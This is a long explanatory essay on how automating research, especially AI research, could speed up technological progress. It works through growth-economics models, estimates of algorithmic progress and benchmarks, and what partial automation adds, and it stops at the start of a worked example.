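# How automating research speeds up progress, and what that means for AI safety

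## Research as a production process

Automating research means using machines to do work that scientists and engineers would otherwise do, such as analysing data, writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. Computers have done parts of this work for decades. AI systems now do far more of it, most of all in AI research. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Unlike most fields, AI research makes products that can themselves do research. Better AI systems can take on more of the next round of work, which may bring still better systems sooner.

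A forecast has to specify how much faster progress becomes, for how long, and in which fields. The speedup is a comparison of growth rates. If a technology used to improve threefold a year and now improves ninefold, progress is twice as fast, because a ninefold improvement is two triplings. At ten times the old speed, a year's progress takes about five weeks. Duration matters just as much, since a tenfold speedup brings nine extra months of progress if it lasts one month and 27 extra years if it lasts three years.

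The choice of field matters for AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a sharp acceleration would leave less time to develop safeguards and laws. They point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people must still manufacture the vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time.

### Knowledge, effort and elasticity

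Economists treat research as a kind of production in which research effort yields discoveries, which add to a stock of knowledge that researchers draw on later. Knowledge differs from most goods because any number of people can use the same piece of it at once. Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million office workers need a million computers, but programmers only have to write the spreadsheet's code once.

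Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists measure the stock of knowledge by what it makes possible, such as output per worker or the number of transistors on a chip. For AI, the usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, which triples when developers can reach the same capability with a third of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, based on the computing power needed to match the text-prediction score of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

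Research effort combines all the people, AI labour, and experimental equipment or computing power that go into the search for new ideas. Economists measure how strongly an output responds to an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output caused by a one per cent change in the input, with the other inputs held fixed. If one per cent more effort yields half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. When output follows a power law, Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a, so doubling an input with an elasticity of 0.5 multiplies the output by the square root of two, a gain of 41%.

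### The idea production function

The standard formula for research, the idea production function, contains two such exponents:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort, in units chosen to avoid a further constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) is the elasticity of discovery with respect to research effort at a given moment. If λ is one, doubling the effort doubles the discoveries. λ is usually lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and large teams are hard to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

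The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology as R^λ divided by A^β. If β is zero, a given effort produces the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is. If β is above zero, each further percentage point takes more effort than the last. Past discoveries may still increase the absolute improvement from a given effort, by supplying tools and methods, as long as β is below one, but if β is above one, the absolute improvement also shrinks as technology advances.

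Chips are a well-documented case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 (Moore's Law), but by the end of the period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Jones derives a β of about 0.2 from this record. For the United States economy as a whole, β is about 3 if λ is one, so ideas have become harder to find much faster there than in chips.

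The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. It is the percentage by which the level of technology eventually rises when research effort rises by one per cent. If λ is one, r is about 5 for chips and about a third for the American economy. Estimating r requires long records of both effort and results, and the estimates are uncertain.

### Three sources of effort

The same formula gives very different results depending on where the research effort comes from. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5, and technology starts at a level of 1, growing at a pace that would triple it in a year.

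| Research effort | Level after 12 months | Level after 18 months | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 2.4 | 3.3 | Growth fades |
| Grows 73% a year | 3.0 | 5.2 | Growth stays steady |
| Rises in proportion to technology | 4.9 | 32 | No finite limit after 22 months |

If research effort is constant, R^λ stays the same while A^β keeps rising, so the growth rate falls. Technology keeps improving, but by ever smaller percentages. This happens for any β above zero, and the size of β affects only how quickly the growth rate falls.

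If research effort grows steadily, technology can grow at a constant rate, provided that R^λ and A^β rise equally fast. That rate is r times the growth rate of effort. If technology grows faster than this, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than effort, and progress slows again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the formula to technology in general, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. Research effort that grows 4% a year, roughly the rate since 1930, then yields 1.25% annual growth in technology. With a projection of rapid growth in AI research effort, the same exponents give a rise of around fiftyfold in a decade, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. This result depends heavily on the assumed growth of effort and on the exponents staying the same far outside the range of the data used to estimate them.

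When a technology supplies the effort for its own research, each improvement increases that effort. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models this for AI systems that do all of the research using a fixed amount of computing power. The amount of AI labour equals computing power multiplied by efficiency, A, so doubling A doubles the research workforce. Substituting this into the formula changes the exponent on A from 1−β to 1+λ−β. The growth rate of A then rises if λ exceeds β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

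In the accelerating case, the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. Some limit would intervene first, so the useful question is how far the curve matches reality before then. Ord also points out that A in these models measures how cheaply AI systems work. An explosion in A is therefore an explosion in labour, and it doesn't tell us how much more intelligent the systems become.

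### Good's argument and Jones's model

The idea behind the closed loop predates the formula. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

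Good's premise establishes that research effort rises with the level of technology. His conclusion also requires effort to rise faster than the remaining problems get harder, and the premise gives no reason to expect this. If effort does not rise that fast, each generation of machines improves on the last by a smaller percentage.

That second half is the subject of Charles Jones's growth model, which *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) introduced to correct a flaw in the leading theories of the day. In those theories β was in effect zero, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) showed that this did not fit the data. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had risen from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s, while productivity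 growth showed no upward trend. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 predicted the 1987 level to within about 5%. Jones therefore assumed diminishing returns to existing knowledge. In his model, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, and a one-off increase in their number speeds up progress only temporarily.

This evidence comes from whole economies, and the exponents may well differ for AI algorithms, but it shows that research can keep increasing for decades without progress accelerating. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach a similar position in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of later models. They conclude that machines that can fully replace workers in production, and so build more machines, raise economic growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research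 alone may or may not have that effect.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Writers on this subject often treat four different things as one, sometimes calling them all "recursive self-improvement". Cunningham and colleagues avoid using that phrase as a technical term because some people apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes almost every technology.

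Research is automatable, in their definition, when AI systems can independently make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory might still employ people at that point because of regulation or slow adoption. Research is automated to the extent that AI systems actually do it, and estimates of that extent depend heavily on the measure used. At Anthropic, the share of code written by AI passed 80% in May 2026, but in August AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

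Acceleration is self-sustaining when the growth rate of AI capabilities keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. An industry that speeds up because investors buy it more chips does not meet this definition, since the speed-up would stop with the purchases. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because a fully automated laboratory with λ below β and a fixed number of chips slows down. Full automation is not always necessary either. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones construct a case in which growth runs to infinity while people still do some of the tasks, as long as machines can replace people easily enough. Self-sustaining acceleration can also end if the exponents change or some input runs short.

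"Intelligence explosion" has two meanings. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, which a temporary burst of progress could achieve. The basic formula makes these meanings look closer than they are, because with fixed exponents, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a definite date. Under Ord's slightly different equation, dA/dt = A·log(A), growth keeps accelerating forever but A stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues also distinguish growth rates that rise without bound from output that becomes infinite in finite time. A forecaster's probability of "an intelligence explosion" is hard to judge until they say which of these would count.

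### An example laboratory

From here on, the calculations use an invented AI laboratory with illustrative figures. Its research effort triples every year. Its algorithmic efficiency also triples, so a result that takes 900 units of computing power this year takes 300 next year and 100 the year after. The laboratory spends half its research budget on people and half on experiments, which mostly means computing power for testing ideas. It does not yet pay for any AI workers.

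The two growth rates follow a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that both quantities triple, based on estimates of algorithmic progress, staff numbers and chip supply. The even split of spending is a simplifying assumption, since the large AI companies do not publish their actual splits.

If the laboratory has settled into steady growth, its technology and research effort grow at the same rate, so its returns to research equal one. If its effort then stopped growing, and β were one, efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. A laboratory that spends its money well divides it between people and experiments so that another dollar brings the same gain from either. Each input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of research effort to that input, which is 0.5 here. Doubling the staff without adding experiments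 would therefore raise research effort by about 41%, or by less if the new people had to wait for computing power.

A forecast for this laboratory, or for a real one, starts with its past progress and how fast its ideas have been getting harder to find. The forecaster then works out how much AI adds when it can do only some of the research tasks, and compares this with measurements of uplift, the factor by which AI raises what a researcher gets done in a given time. Shortages of computing power and long training runs can reduce the gain, so the forecaster accounts for them before adding the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and asking whether the acceleration sustains itself. Next come the slower feedback loops through chips, factories and investment, followed by the effects on other sciences and the wider economy. The forecaster can then compare the predicted pace with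 measured AI progress, break it down by kind of research, and use it in decisions about AI safety.

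## Measuring progress and how fast ideas get harder to find

Estimates of past progress depend on what is measured. Algorithmic efficiency is the closest match to A in the idea production function, because it excludes gains from buying more chips. But it is hard to observe, because companies rarely train a new model just to match an old one. Researchers therefore infer it from the release dates, training compute and test results of models that companies built for other purposes.

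### Four yardsticks

Effective compute is training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency triples and the training run uses four times as much computing power, effective compute rises twelvefold. The new model should be about as capable as one built with the old methods and twelve times the original computing power. The measure works less well for distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Anson Ho points out that distillation makes it cheaper to match an existing model but does not help developers go beyond the best one.

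Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, measure what a finished model can do. Most become too easy within months or a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining many benchmarks on one scale, and Epoch AI uses their method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They fitted a single equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

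score = S(a · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a is one, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units above, and 95% at three. Near the top, large differences in capability produce small differences in score. Fitting all the benchmarks together puts two models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models were tested on both.

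The index still needs a supply of hard benchmarks. When no model does well on a new one, the method tends to overestimate its difficulty. The index also leaves out speed and price, and it reduces a model's strengths to one number. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Someone forecasting the automation of AI research would probably care more about the software score.

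The time horizon measures progress in a more intuitive unit, the time that tasks take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR finds out how long each task takes skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

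METR warns that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the current horizon. If today's horizon is half the measured value, every forecast date moves later by one doubling time. If the doubling time is five months instead of seven, the horizon forecast for five years from now is about eleven times longer.

The time horizon covers only software tasks, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that AI companies put disproportionate effort into coding. The measure also saturates when METR runs short of tasks that the best models fail, and METR added longer tasks in early 2026. A 50% success rate is too low for work in which mistakes are serious or hard to spot, so METR also publishes horizons at 80% reliability. Readers of the post observed that the 50% horizon had recently risen faster than the 80% horizon, which may mean that the 50% figures for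 the newest models are very noisy.

### Converting one yardstick into another

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links the time horizon to computing power by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family share the same training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect computing power. The estimated elasticity is about 0.45, which means that ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. For the ECI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 6.5 points whenever training computing power rises 2.7-fold, or 15 points for a tenfold rise.

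Suppose that each year the example laboratory's training runs use four times as much computing power, close to the historical trend for leading models, and its algorithmic efficiency triples. The conversions then give the following results.

| Yardstick | Change in one year |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 12 times |
| ECI | 16 points higher |
| Time horizon | 3.1 times, doubling about every seven months |

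These conversions are rough. Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper also links capability scores directly to time horizons. Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a horizon 40 times as long, and the scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, which implies that horizons grow 7.6-fold a year and double about every four months, much faster than in the table. The paper uses its own units, in which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so this relationship can't be applied to published ECI scores.

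### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text in standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data, and added terms that allow the error for a given size and amount of data to fall each year. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain a year. The estimate covers pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, but not post-training, the later phases in which developers teach the model to follow instructions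 and solve problems.

Whitfill and colleagues take a different route. The time horizon grows because training runs get bigger and because algorithms improve, so they work out how much effective compute the growth in the horizon would require and subtract the growth in training computing power:

growth of efficiency = (growth of horizon ÷ elasticity) − growth of training computing power

With the horizon doubling every seven months and computing power quadrupling every year, an elasticity of 0.454 gives 1.19/0.454 − 1.39 = 1.23 in natural logarithms, or about 3.4-fold a year. Their own data give 3.5-fold. The answer is sensitive to the elasticity, falling from 4.9-fold at 0.40 to 2.7-fold at 0.50.

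| Estimate | Gain in efficiency a year | Range | Measure of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 | Text prediction |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 | Time horizon |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1 to 50 | Combined benchmarks |
| Epoch AI | 10 times | 2 to 50 | Author's judgement, covering all training |

The ranges are 95% intervals or spreads across model families, except Epoch AI's, which is an 80% interval. A later recalculation with updated data widened the interval for the 2024 estimate to 1.5–64.

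The estimates differ partly because they cover different amounts of the process. Post-training has produced large gains since 2024, and a measure of text prediction misses them. The time horizon and the combined benchmarks pick up some of these gains, but little public data exists on how much computing power companies use for post-training. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe the 3.5-fold estimate as covering the whole process, while Epoch AI classes it as mostly pretraining. Epoch AI's tenfold figure is a best guess for the whole process.

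Estimates also depend on which models are included. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a given level of capability with less computing power than any earlier model. This measures how quickly followers can catch up, and it can include savings from distillation. The 60-fold figure is an average using weights the author chose, and Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold for the same work. This kind of method can produce absurd results when models are released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computing power. Extrapolated over a year, that difference implies a gain of more than 200 million-fold.

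The statistical models also rest on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimate much too high or much too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimated one. Part of the measured gain also depends on the size of training runs, since some improvements save more computing power in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 72% of the gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, from older networks called LSTMs to the transformers that language models use today.

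Agreement between estimates of algorithmic progress is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates may measure different things. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year: the 2024 estimate for training, a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The price-based figure reflects the cost of running a model, which need not fall at the same pace as the cost of training one.

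Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Ho doubts that changes in model design alone could deliver tenfold gains every year, and thinks carefully filtered and machine-written training text accounts for much of the difference. A forecaster who uses the higher figure should therefore count spending on data as research effort.

### Deriving the returns to research

The returns to research, r, compare the growth of technology with the growth of effort. In the idea production function, the growth rate of technology, g_A, equals R^λ divided by A^β. Taking logarithms gives

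log g_A = λ · log R − β · log A

The next step is to ask how each side changes over time. The logarithm of R rises at the growth rate of effort, g_R, and the logarithm of A rises at g_A, so

change in log g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A

On a steady growth path g_A is constant, and the left-hand side is zero. Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The growth rates in this ratio are natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so tripling in a year is a growth rate of 1.10 and doubling is 0.69. Percentages would give the wrong answer when growth is this fast. Tripling is a 200% rise and doubling is a 100% rise, which would make the ratio 2 instead of the correct 1.58.

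For the example laboratory, tripling over tripling gives an r of one. The table shows what happens if its forecasters have misjudged either number.

| Efficiency grows each year by | Effort doubles | Effort triples | Effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3.5 times | 1.81 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| 10 times | 3.32 | 2.10 | 1.43 |

If r is above one, progress could accelerate without more chips once AI systems did all the research. The published range of r for algorithmic progress is therefore wide enough to change the forecast completely. Even if the threefold figure is right, a careful forecaster would try r values of 0.68 and 1.58 for this laboratory, as well as one.

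The formula needs a measure of technology that grows exponentially when effort does. Algorithmic efficiency fits, but the ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so dividing its percentage growth by the growth of effort would produce a meaningless number. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by defining capability as the exponential of the ECI.

### Adding up research effort

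Research effort has several inputs that grow at different speeds. Its growth rate is an average of theirs, weighted by each input's share of spending:

g_R = S_people · g_people + S_experiments · g_experiments + S_AI · g_AI

Each S is an input's share of the research budget, used as a proxy for that input's elasticity. The example laboratory splits its budget evenly between people and experiments, so each S is 0.5. If its staff doubles every year and its experimental computing power grows 4.5-fold, its research effort grows by a factor of √(2 × 4.5) = 3 each year.

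Cunningham and colleagues put the growth in staff at leading AI companies at about two to three times a year, and the growth in the world's AI chips at about 3.3 times. When staff and computing power for experiments both roughly triple, the weight given to each hardly affects the growth in total research effort. Their calibration leaves out AI workers, and nobody outside the companies knows what share of spending goes to them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI labour stayed at 5% of the budget, a hundredfold increase in its quantity would raise total effort by about 26%.

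Another method starts with total research spending and subtracts the growth in prices. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Computing power grows faster than spending on it, because each dollar buys more every year. Researchers' pay does not fall as computing prices do, so the calculation needs a price index that combines the two, and no standard index fits AI research. The spending figures also include the cost of serving customers, which is not research. For OpenAI, Whitfill and colleagues use an existing estimate of r, 0.95, which gives people about two-thirds of the weight.

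### Chips, crops and medicines

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). They looked for fields where they could match a measure of progress to the research behind it. For most fields, they measured research effort as an effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by that number. If λ is one, research productivity equals A^−β, so it falls over time whenever β is above zero.

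Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years. As a result, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by the end of that period as at the start. That number grew about 35% a year over the same period, and dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5 for chips.

Crop research shows a much weaker return. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. By the narrower of two measures, research on corn and soybean seeds rose more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009. Yields grew a little over 1% a year while research grew more than 7% a year, so r is roughly 0.2.

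In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared research spending with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved. Approvals per unit of research fell by about 3.5% a year from 1970 to 2015. They also found declines in the years of life saved per clinical trial and per scientific paper for both cancer and heart disease.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in medicines, yet chips have the highest r of all these fields. Falling research productivity does not by itself show that returns are low, because returns also depend on how much the technology improved over the same period.

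The figures for the whole American economy are less certain. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalyzed the same data. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew 1.41% a year and research effort 5.15%, so the simple ratio gives an r of 0.27, close to Bloom and colleagues' 0.32. But the two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data are about as informative about λ and β separately as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort as measured here had no effect on productivity. Most economists would find that hard to believe, but rejecting it requires evidence from outside the data. If λ is above zero, their model gives an r of about 0.25.

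### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate r. Dividing growth rates needs the least data. Linear regression needs frequent observations of a technology that never gets worse. Maximum likelihood finds the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable, allowing for random ups and downs in progress. Bayesian estimation starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it with the available data, so it can work with very few observations.

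Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They converted gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing power, and measured effort by the number of tests contributors ran each day on proposed changes. With 255 observations, maximum likelihood estimation gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The data provide reasonably good evidence that effort matters, but do not settle whether r is below one.

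For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of improvement over several years, so they used the Bayesian method. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under constraints such as a limited budget.

| Field | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
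| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one, and it rests on limited data. Erdil and colleagues estimated the rate of improvement by combining the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The ranges also assume that the formula is right, and a single observation per field is not enough to test that.

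### Signs of a bad estimate

Many estimates use the number of researchers as a stand-in for research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does this for AI software and finds that efficiency has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. The four software estimates above use counts of people who published papers. A headcount doesn't reflect changes in skill, and the result depends on who is counted. In a young field, the number of people at the leading projects can grow much faster than the number working on the subject worldwide, because the leading projects start with fewer people. A company's total staff is a poor measure of research effort because it includes salespeople and lawyers.

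A headcount also leaves out experiments. In the example laboratory, staff doubles each year, experimental computing power grows 4.5-fold, and total effort triples. A forecaster who counts only staff gets an r of 1.58 instead of one, because they mistake the growth in experiments for a higher return on each researcher. Counting only experimental computing power gives 0.73. The Stockfish estimate also leaves out staff, since it counts tests but not programmers. Experiments are a large input at AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to work other than final training runs.

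Short records are another problem. The formula has three unknowns, λ, β and a constant that sets the units, and random variation adds at least one more, so Erdil and colleagues put the minimum at four observations. In practice forecasters need far more, because technology and effort have both grown almost exponentially in AI, which lets them estimate the ratio r but not λ and β separately. The ratio is enough to forecast steady growth, but not how quickly progress would respond to a sudden jump in effort, which automation would bring. Public estimates of the computing power used in training are also much less certain for models released since 2024.

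Rapid progress may also attract effort instead of resulting from it, because investors and researchers move into fields that look promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside event that changed how much effort went into Stockfish without otherwise affecting its progress, but did not find one they could use.

Dividing growth rates misestimates r when growth is not steady. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, which would put r at 2.4, almost three times the maximum-likelihood estimate. Progress on the program was uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The derivation above shows that, in simpler cases, the ratio overstates r if progress is slowing down, because g_A is still higher than current effort can sustain. If the example laboratory's efficiency and effort both tripled this year, the ratio would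 be one. But if the growth rate of efficiency was also falling by about 18% a year, the true r would be 0.64, with β at 0.5.

Whitfill and colleagues argue that this matters little for AI, because inputs are growing so fast that progress settles into a steady path within months. How quickly it settles depends on β. If efficiency triples every year and β is one, half of any small gap from the steady path closes in about eight months. If β is 0.2, as for chips, closing half the gap takes more than three years, which is longer than much of the available record for modern language models.

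## Working out what partial automation adds to research

Forecasters can use the returns to research to estimate how much progress extra effort brings, but they also need to estimate how much effort rises when AI takes over part of the work. The simplest approach is to multiply every researcher's output by the same factor. One of the three models in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) does roughly this. A single multiplier doesn't account for work that AI can't do, so most economists now divide research into tasks and ask which ones machines perform.

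### Research as a bundle of tasks

Aghion and colleagues treat a discovery as the product of many tasks, such as obtaining data, solving equations and running experiments. People do a task until someone automates it, and from then on machines can do it instead. Suppose machines do a share m of the tasks. If the laboratory spreads its machines (K) and its researchers (L) evenly over their own tasks, each automated task gets K/m units of machine work and each remaining task gets L/(1−m) units of human work. Research effort combines them:

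R = [m · (K/m)^ρ + (1−m) · (L/(1−m))^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, a discovery needs all tasks in fixed proportion, so the scarcest one limits the rate of discovery. Aghion and colleagues focus on values between zero and one, where tasks can partly replace one another but even unlimited work on some can't make up for too little work on the rest.

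Automating another task lets people concentrate on fewer tasks but spreads the machines across more. This helps only if each automated task already gets more machine work than each remaining task gets human work. A laboratory that can afford to run only a few AI workers gains nothing by giving them a wider range of jobs.

### Steady growth, faster growth and explosion

Suppose machines take over a batch of tasks and automation then stops. As machines become plentiful, research effort approaches a ceiling set by the people:

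ceiling = L / (1−m)^(1/(1−σ))

If four fifths of the tasks are automated and all tasks are needed in fixed proportions, researchers can do at most five times what they could do unaided. Like any one-off increase in effort, this speeds up progress only temporarily if β is above zero, but technology ends up at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached.

The result changes if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The human share never reaches zero, but the same researchers work on ever fewer tasks, so research effort keeps growing. If λ is one and machines are plentiful enough, technology settles into steady growth at the rate

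g_A = (g_L + q/(1−σ)) / β

where g_L is the growth rate of the number of researchers and q is the rate at which the human share shrinks. If machines take over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, research effort grows about 23% a year without a single new researcher.

Complete automation removes people from the formula. In the version Aghion and colleagues analyse, machines produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output pays for more machines. If β is below one, output reaches infinity in a finite time. This result depends on buying more machines, so it does not show that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would accelerate.

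Growth can also explode before automation is complete if σ is one. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines do half the tasks in both research and ordinary production, and β is 0.5. Growth explodes in this case if a one per cent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a per cent. The economist Philip Trammell found an error in the published proof of the general result and supplied a correct one. If σ is above one, growth explodes under fairly general conditions with no further automation, because enough machines can make up for having no researchers. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason for assuming σ is below one.

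### Baumol's argument

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, and spending shifts towards work whose productivity is hard to raise. That work increasingly determines how fast the whole economy grows.

The same reasoning applies to research. Even if a superintelligent AI did some tasks infinitely well, the others would limit the pace of discovery. Aghion and colleagues point to computers, which have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War without economic growth accelerating. They add that Baumol's argument can hold even after complete automation, because natural laws limit some processes no matter how clever the operator is. For example, the laws of thermodynamics cap the efficiency of power plants.

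Automation may also do nothing to stop ideas getting harder to find. Aghion and colleagues allow for one exception. Ideas may be getting harder to find partly because people have more and more to learn before they reach the edge of their field, and an AI system that can absorb far more knowledge might avoid that problem.

### How much AI does, and how well

Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's two co-authors, adapted the task model to particular fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he asks how much progress a fixed research budget buys. His answer depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. The parameter θ represents this last factor and converts to the elasticity of substitution as σ = 1/(1−θ). In the model, laboratories use a machine for a task only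 if it is cheaper than a person.

If machines become g times as productive at the tasks they already do, the pace of research initially rises by

speed-up = [s · g^−(1−σ) + (1−s)]^(−1/(1−σ))

where s is the share of the budget that went on machines before the improvement. For small improvements, the elasticity is simply s. About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on things other than labour. With s at a third and σ at 0.5, infinitely productive machines would raise the pace of research only 2.25-fold. If AI did only half of the work in that third, leaving the rest to microscopes, buildings and other equipment, the limit would be 1.44-fold.

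Taking over work from people makes much more difference. Suppose machines start with half of all tasks and a third of the budget, and σ is still 0.5. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the work that people still do, the pace of research could rise at most fourfold. If they took over 90%, the limit would be 225-fold. However productive machines become, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until they take over about half of the human tasks. If they took over 60%, they would have to become about 100 times as productive as before to reach a tenfold acceleration, and if they took over 80%, about ten times as productive.

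A σ of 0.5 is close to the median in a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They estimated σ from differences in the people who worked together, not in machines, so the figure may not carry over to AI. Jones also points out that computers do the matrix calculations behind economic statistics vastly faster than people can, yet our understanding of economics has not improved nearly as much. This suggests σ is well below one but does not give a precise value.

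### Working the example

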